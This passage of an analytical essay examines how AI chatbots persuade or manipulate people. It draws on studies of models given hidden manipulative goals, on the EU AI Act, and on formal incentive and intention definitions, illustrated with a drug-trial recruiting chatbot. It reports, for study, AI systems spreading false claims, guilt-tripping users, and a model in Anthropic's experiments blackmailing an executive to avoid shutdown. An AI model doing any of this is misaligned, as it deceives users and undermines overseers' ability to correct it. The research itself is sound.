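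People had signed up for these conversations as part of a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

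The secret chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it, so the experiment doesn't show that manipulation works less well than persuasion. Whether a chatbot hides its purpose also doesn't settle how to classify its influence, because it can give good reasons while hiding its purpose or lie while openly trying to persuade.

### Why the size of an effect doesn't identify the influence

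Comparing someone's opinion before and after a conversation shows how much it changed. Persuasion and manipulation differ in how the change came about, so both can produce the same amount of change.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue either for it or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that was not statistically significant. But 22.8 percent of the model's checkable claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5 percent when it argued against one. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, much of the influence on the first group was manipulation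 of information, while the influence on the second was much closer to persuasion.

When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favor of conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to about 4.6 points, so false claims evidently accounted for much of the original effect. The model still moved people toward the theories, about nine in ten of which were false, although only 5.9 percent of its claims were now false. A model can therefore move people toward a false belief largely by choosing which true things to mention.

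People don't seem to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. Even accurate claims may not amount to persuasion in Faden and Beauchamp's sense if they arrive too quickly for anyone to weigh them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims.

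Classification is also complicated when nobody is trying to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI discussed conspiracy theories without being told to change the person's mind, though it could still supply facts and counterarguments. Belief in the theories fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable loss of effect compared with an AI that was told to persuade. On a strict reading of the 1986 definition, the first AI wasn't persuading anyone, although it gave people the same sort of reasons as the second and changed their minds about as much.

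One way to separate the effect of information from other influences is to compare people's choices with those of a perfectly rational listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular option. In a version where the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded with 51 percent of human targets. A rational computer program given the same information would have chosen that option only 2 percent of the time, so something besides the information influenced people. That could have been manipulation, but they may also have misread the game or gone along with a confident partner.

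Opinion change is also the wrong outcome to measure for a theory of consent, because consent is an act. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an AI conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but across models and strategies, effects on attitudes didn't correlate with effects on behavior. A chatbot might therefore get Dana to enroll even if it barely changes what she thinks of the drug.

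### Measuring manipulation separately

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured manipulative behavior and its results separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of the same kind in two conditions, but told it to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive anyone in the other. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

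Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't. Yet on the policy questions, people who talked to the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

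The separation is an improvement, but the eight tactics are mostly psychological and cover only part of what Faden and Beauchamp meant by manipulation. A response that quoted an accurate but misleading statistic, as in Dana's second conversation, could be classified as non-manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't measure how easily people could have resisted, which the 1986 model requires for judging whether manipulation controlled anyone.

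Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared outcomes instead of counting tactics. They asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with help from either a neutral AI agent or one with a hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics did not significantly change how often people switched. Most people rated the manipulative agents as helpful, so asking them whether they felt controlled, as the Decision Making Control Instrument does, would probably have missed much of the influence.

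Researchers can get closer to measuring resistibility by telling people about the influence and seeing whether it still works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all sixty British policy issues tested, while labeling it as AI made little difference. In *Just the Facts*, however, a similar warning produced no detectable reduction. Hiding the intent doesn't reliably increase persuasion either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied chatbots that promoted sponsored books. They report a persuasion rate of 55.5 percent when the books were labeled and 40.7 percent when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent.

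Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims afterward. In their first study, belief in the conspiracy theory then fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This suggests that people's new beliefs had depended on claims they would not have accepted if they had known the truth. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, so some of the drop may reflect that conversation's own influence.

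### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if the technique meets three conditions. It must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

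The Act's ban partly resembles the 1986 model, since both depend on whether the influence succeeded and whether the person could still make an informed decision. The Act is less strict about intention, because neither the distortion nor the harm has to be intended. The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from the ban and allow it to appeal to emotion as well as reason, whereas Faden and Beauchamp would classify many emotional appeals as manipulation.

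The biggest difference is that the ban requires significant harm. If the chatbot lies to Dana about the placebo and the trial turns out to be safe and good for her, her consent isn't autonomous, but the ban may not apply. The threat to stop her prescriptions is also hard to fit under the ban, because it could coerce her without impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She would know exactly what she was choosing and why. Lawyers might have to rely on the clause about vulnerabilities, or on some other law.

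Akbulut and colleagues chose not to wait for significant harm in their experiments, partly because causing it would be unethical. They also argue that a developer testing a model before release can observe the model's behavior much more reliably than its eventual consequences. Such testing requires a definition of manipulation that applies to what the model does.

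## Formal definitions of manipulation by AI

Faden and Beauchamp define manipulation by exclusion, as intentional and successful influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. This definition isn't much help to a developer who needs to know what to look for when testing a chatbot. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that checks a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of a meal he ordered. Klenk argues that placing manipulation on a continuum between rational persuasion and coercion gives us no reliable way to classify such a message. The middle of the continuum also contains harmless influence, such as a job applicant's smart outfit, and how much influence falls in the middle depends on how we define the two ends.

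A developer who tried to remove all influence between persuasion and coercion would remove much that nobody minds. Testing for manipulation therefore requires a feature that manipulative influence has and other influence lacks.

### Candidates for the missing feature

Many writers think the missing feature is that the influence is hidden, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, still describes manipulation as often covert. Klenk's counterexample is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The smell may influence the buyers even if they know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk also points out that people make many decisions through processes they aren't conscious of, and that influences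 on those processes are often legitimate.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) nevertheless think, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, that manipulation probably has to be covert. They count influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. That would make the cookies coercive for a buyer who notices the trick and resents it. But the smell isn't a threat, and she can walk out of the house, so Klenk's view is more convincing.

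A second proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Akbulut and colleagues used a version of it in their tests of Gemini, defining manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Klenk objects that charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without bypassing their reason. Someone under peer pressure may think carefully about whether to risk her friends' disapproval. Conversely, we often accept what a credible speaker tells us without deliberating, and the speaker usually isn't manipulating us.

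Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combined several proposals in an either-or definition. A language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if at least one of three things causes the response:

- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion;
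- the person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if she doesn't do what it says.

The agent needn't intend anything. It benefits if the person's response improves its score on its training objective, and Kenton and colleagues use this benefit to separate manipulation from mere error. They admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a sad story or a joke that depends on a momentary false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about all such behavior, even when it does some good. The third condition also has no upper limit, so it includes the irresistible threats that Faden and Beauchamp call coercion. Klenk objects on practical grounds that the three conditions need different remedies. A disclaimer might help against hidden influence but would do little against pressure.

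Other accounts are based on the influencer instead of the influence. On Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator intends to make someone believe, want or feel something that she shouldn't. The account works well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails. It works less well for a shop owner whose software tests different web pages and automatically keeps whichever sells most. If the winning page makes it very tiring to cancel a subscription, the customers have been manipulated, although the owner only wanted a page that sold well.

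Klenk's own criterion, indifference, is meant to handle this case. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For software, Klenk replaces the influencer's aim with the function of the chosen means, so the software doesn't have to have intentions. By this criterion, the web page is manipulative because the software kept it for the sales it produced and not for the information it gave customers.

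But the job applicant also chose his outfit because it would work, so he seems to be a manipulator by Klenk's criterion. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk that every generative AI system will turn out to be manipulative. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. That test would be useful, but someone would first have to specify what revealing reasons involves.

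### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four elements from which one could build a definition, and the problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may manipulate people simply because it imitates manipulative text in its training data, and a system that has an incentive may fail to discover a tactic that would increase its reward. Intent is meant to separate systematic behavior from accidents, such as a tactic that a system tries once at random while learning, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Covertness is hard to measure because both users and designers may misunderstand how a system works.

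One way to assess harm is to ask whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. Researchers can estimate how she would have changed without the system. Comparing her with how she was beforehand would treat all change as harmful, even when a news service has kept her informed. For this estimate, they have to decide what "without the system" means. For a social media feed, it could mean posts in random order, posts in chronological order or a competitor's feed. If one of these would have moved her to the left and another to the right, the choice between them is partly political.

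### Diagrams of an AI system's incentives

The incentive element has the most developed mathematics. A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for an agent's decisions, for the events and conditions around it, and for its reward. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out what an agent has reason to influence. In one of their examples, a recommender system earns reward when a user clicks on posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect her later clicks, so the system may earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make her easier to predict.

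The chatbot that recruits Dana for a drug trial makes a simpler example. Suppose the company trains it with a reward of 1 for each user who enrolls, and it can send each user one of three messages. A bare notice that the trial exists enrolls 10 users in 100. A sound argument, which sets out the earlier results, the side effects and the chance of getting a placebo, enrolls 30. A message that makes users feel guilty about patients who will go on suffering if nobody volunteers enrolls 50. Assume that anyone who would enroll after the notice would also enroll after the argument, and that anyone who would enroll after the argument would also enroll after the guilt message. The messages work only by changing the user's state, meaning her beliefs and feelings, so the diagram is a single path:

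message → user's state → enrollment → reward

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* by supposing that an agent's decision stays the same, but a variable X takes the value it would have had after a different decision, d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if this change would alter its expected reward under every optimal policy. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the reward and X_d is the value X would take after d.

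The chatbot's best policy is to send the guilt message, which earns 0.5 per user on average. If it sent that message but users ended up in the state that the argument would have produced, it would earn 0.3. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's state. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive over a variable X if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to the reward. The path shows only that an incentive is possible. If all three messages enrolled 50 users, the path would still exist, but the chatbot would gain nothing by choosing one message over another.

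If the company bans the guilt message, the best remaining message is the argument, which earns 0.3. The chatbot would earn 0.1 if users were in the state that the notice would have produced, so it still has an incentive to control their state. Faden and Beauchamp would call the guilt message manipulation and the argument persuasion, as long as users accepted it freely. The incentive test flags both because the chatbot earns more by changing users' minds in each case. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a system that chooses math exercises for students, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without that incentive.

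### From incentive to intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses the same kind of model to define intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if Alice were going to lose her car anyway.

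The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting, and it identifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. It excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes and circumstances would make the other action as good.

Suppose the chatbot sends the guilt message when it could have sent the argument. Of every 100 users, 20 enroll only because of the guilt. If those 20 ended up in the same state after the argument, the argument would also enroll 50 users and would be just as good for the chatbot. The chatbot therefore intends to change their state and to enroll them. If the guilt message is compared with the notice instead, the chatbot has the same intentions toward the 20 users whom the argument would also have won over. It doesn't intend to enroll the 10 who would have joined after any message.

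If the company bans the guilt message, then by the same test the chatbot intends to change the state of the 20 users whom only the argument wins over. Like the incentive test, this test flags both messages. This fits the 1986 model, in which persuasion is as intentional as manipulation.

Faden and Beauchamp left open whether influencers intend an effect merely because they know it is practically certain. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, that knowledge alone doesn't make the effect intended. If the guilt message leaves some users anxious for weeks, and the anxiety doesn't help enroll them, the chatbot didn't intend the anxiety, however predictable it was. This narrow sense of intention helps explain the chatbot's behavior, but it shouldn't limit what the company is responsible for.

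Since researchers can't easily inspect a model's goals and beliefs, Ward and colleagues also propose testing its behavior by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system then acts differently. They tried this informally on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. The company could similarly tell its chatbot that a user has already enrolled, and see whether the guilt messages stop.

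Another of their trials shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. They also suggest that it may have recognized them, but that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The behavioral test matches their main definition only if a system consistently pursues its goals and adapts to changes in its situation, and they say it is unclear how far language models do this.

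### Manipulation without a manipulator

The behavioral test offers one way to attribute intent to a model in Anthropic's blackmail experiments without deciding whether it has a mind. If the model stopped threatening the executive once it learned that he had canceled the shutdown, we could say it had intended to prevent the shutdown.

The problem is harder when a chatbot sends guilt messages only because it learned to from its training data, as the influence may then be unintended by both the company and the chatbot. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) would call this non-strategic manipulation, since it doesn't respond to incentives. For Kenton and colleagues, it counts as manipulation only if the user's response benefits the chatbot. Under the 1986 model, unintended influence isn't manipulation and can't control anyone.

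That last result is hard to accept. Illness doesn't count as controlling anyone in the model either, but unlike an illness, a chatbot's bad habit is the responsibility of a company that can stop it. If the intention requirement is meant to identify influence that somebody should have prevented, it makes sense to relax it here.

Definitions of deception divide in a similar way. According to Carroll and colleagues, writers broadly agree that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. An AI system would then need intentions and beliefs to deceive anyone. Kenton and colleagues avoid this requirement by adapting a definition from research on animal signals. On their definition, an AI deceives a person if her response to its signal benefits the AI and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X, but X is false. They also count withholding a signal. *AI Deception*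 (2025), a survey of the field, also bases its formal definition on animal signaling. A guilt-inducing message that states only truths and implies nothing false isn't deceptive in either sense, so a developer who tested only for deception would miss it.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training systems so that they have no incentive to control certain parts of the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designers choose a default decision and estimate how the delicate part would have turned out under that decision. They then calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had turned out that way, whatever the agent actually did.

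Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

If the company treats the user's state as delicate and makes the notice the default, the chatbot earns credit only for users who would have enrolled after the notice.

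| Message | Users who enroll, per 100 | Enrollments that earn credit, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | 10 | 10 |
| Sound argument | 30 | 10 |
| Guilt message | 50 | 10 |

The chatbot no longer has an incentive to make users feel guilty, but it also has no incentive to argue well or to avoid the guilt message, which it might still send by chance or out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues recognize that this kind of training doesn't prevent side effects. In their simulation of a recommender system, it slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if unintended influence does little harm, which they say is hard to prove.

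The company could do better by separating the user's beliefs about the trial from her feelings of guilt, and treating only the guilt as delicate. If the argument works entirely through beliefs and the guilt message entirely through guilt, the argument would earn credit for 30 users and the guilt message for 10. The company wants this result, but reached it by deciding for itself which influences on the user were acceptable. A lie about the placebo would still earn full credit, because it works through beliefs. A true account of other patients' suffering might lose credit for making people feel guilty, even if guilt was a reasonable response. Carroll and colleagues add that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences may not be clear enough to draw in a diagram, and that an AI system may not represent people in those terms.

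### Resistibility and the quality of reasons

The causal definitions capture two parts of what Faden and Beauchamp meant by manipulation. One is intention, at least in the narrow sense. The other is success, since an agent can't intentionally cause a user to enroll if she doesn't enroll. The definitions don't capture whether the influence gave the user good reasons or whether she could have resisted it. They also don't distinguish coercion from persuasion or manipulation, because the diagram would still have the same shape if the chatbot threatened to stop renewing users' prescriptions.

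Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gets closer to the quality of reasons without relying on mental states in the machine. Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse after seeing all the relevant information and having enough time to think. He calls these conditions "semi-ideal" because researchers could put people in them, or nearly. The company could give users full information and a week to consider it, then ask whether they endorse having enrolled. If most of those who enrolled after the argument endorsed it, and most of the 20 moved only by guilt did not, Tarsney's definition would separate two messages that the causal tests treat alike.

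Under Tarsney's definition, a guilt trip that pushed someone into a choice she would endorse on reflection would not be manipulative. Tarsney opposes letting AI systems manipulate people for their own good, such as by exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise. But if the exaggeration gets someone to exercise as she would want to after full reflection, his definitions make it deceptive but not manipulative. In Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 model, it would matter how easily she could have resisted, but not whether she later approved.

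Enrollment rates don't measure resistibility. The 50 users who enroll after the guilt message may have felt a mild twinge they could have ignored, or tried hard to refuse and failed. A causal model could represent the difference. In a version of the recommender example, Ward and colleagues change the rule that connects what a user sees to what she watches, to represent a user who isn't tempted by addictive posts. Experiments that warn some users about the guilt message, or let them practice saying no, could show how the rule should change in that case.
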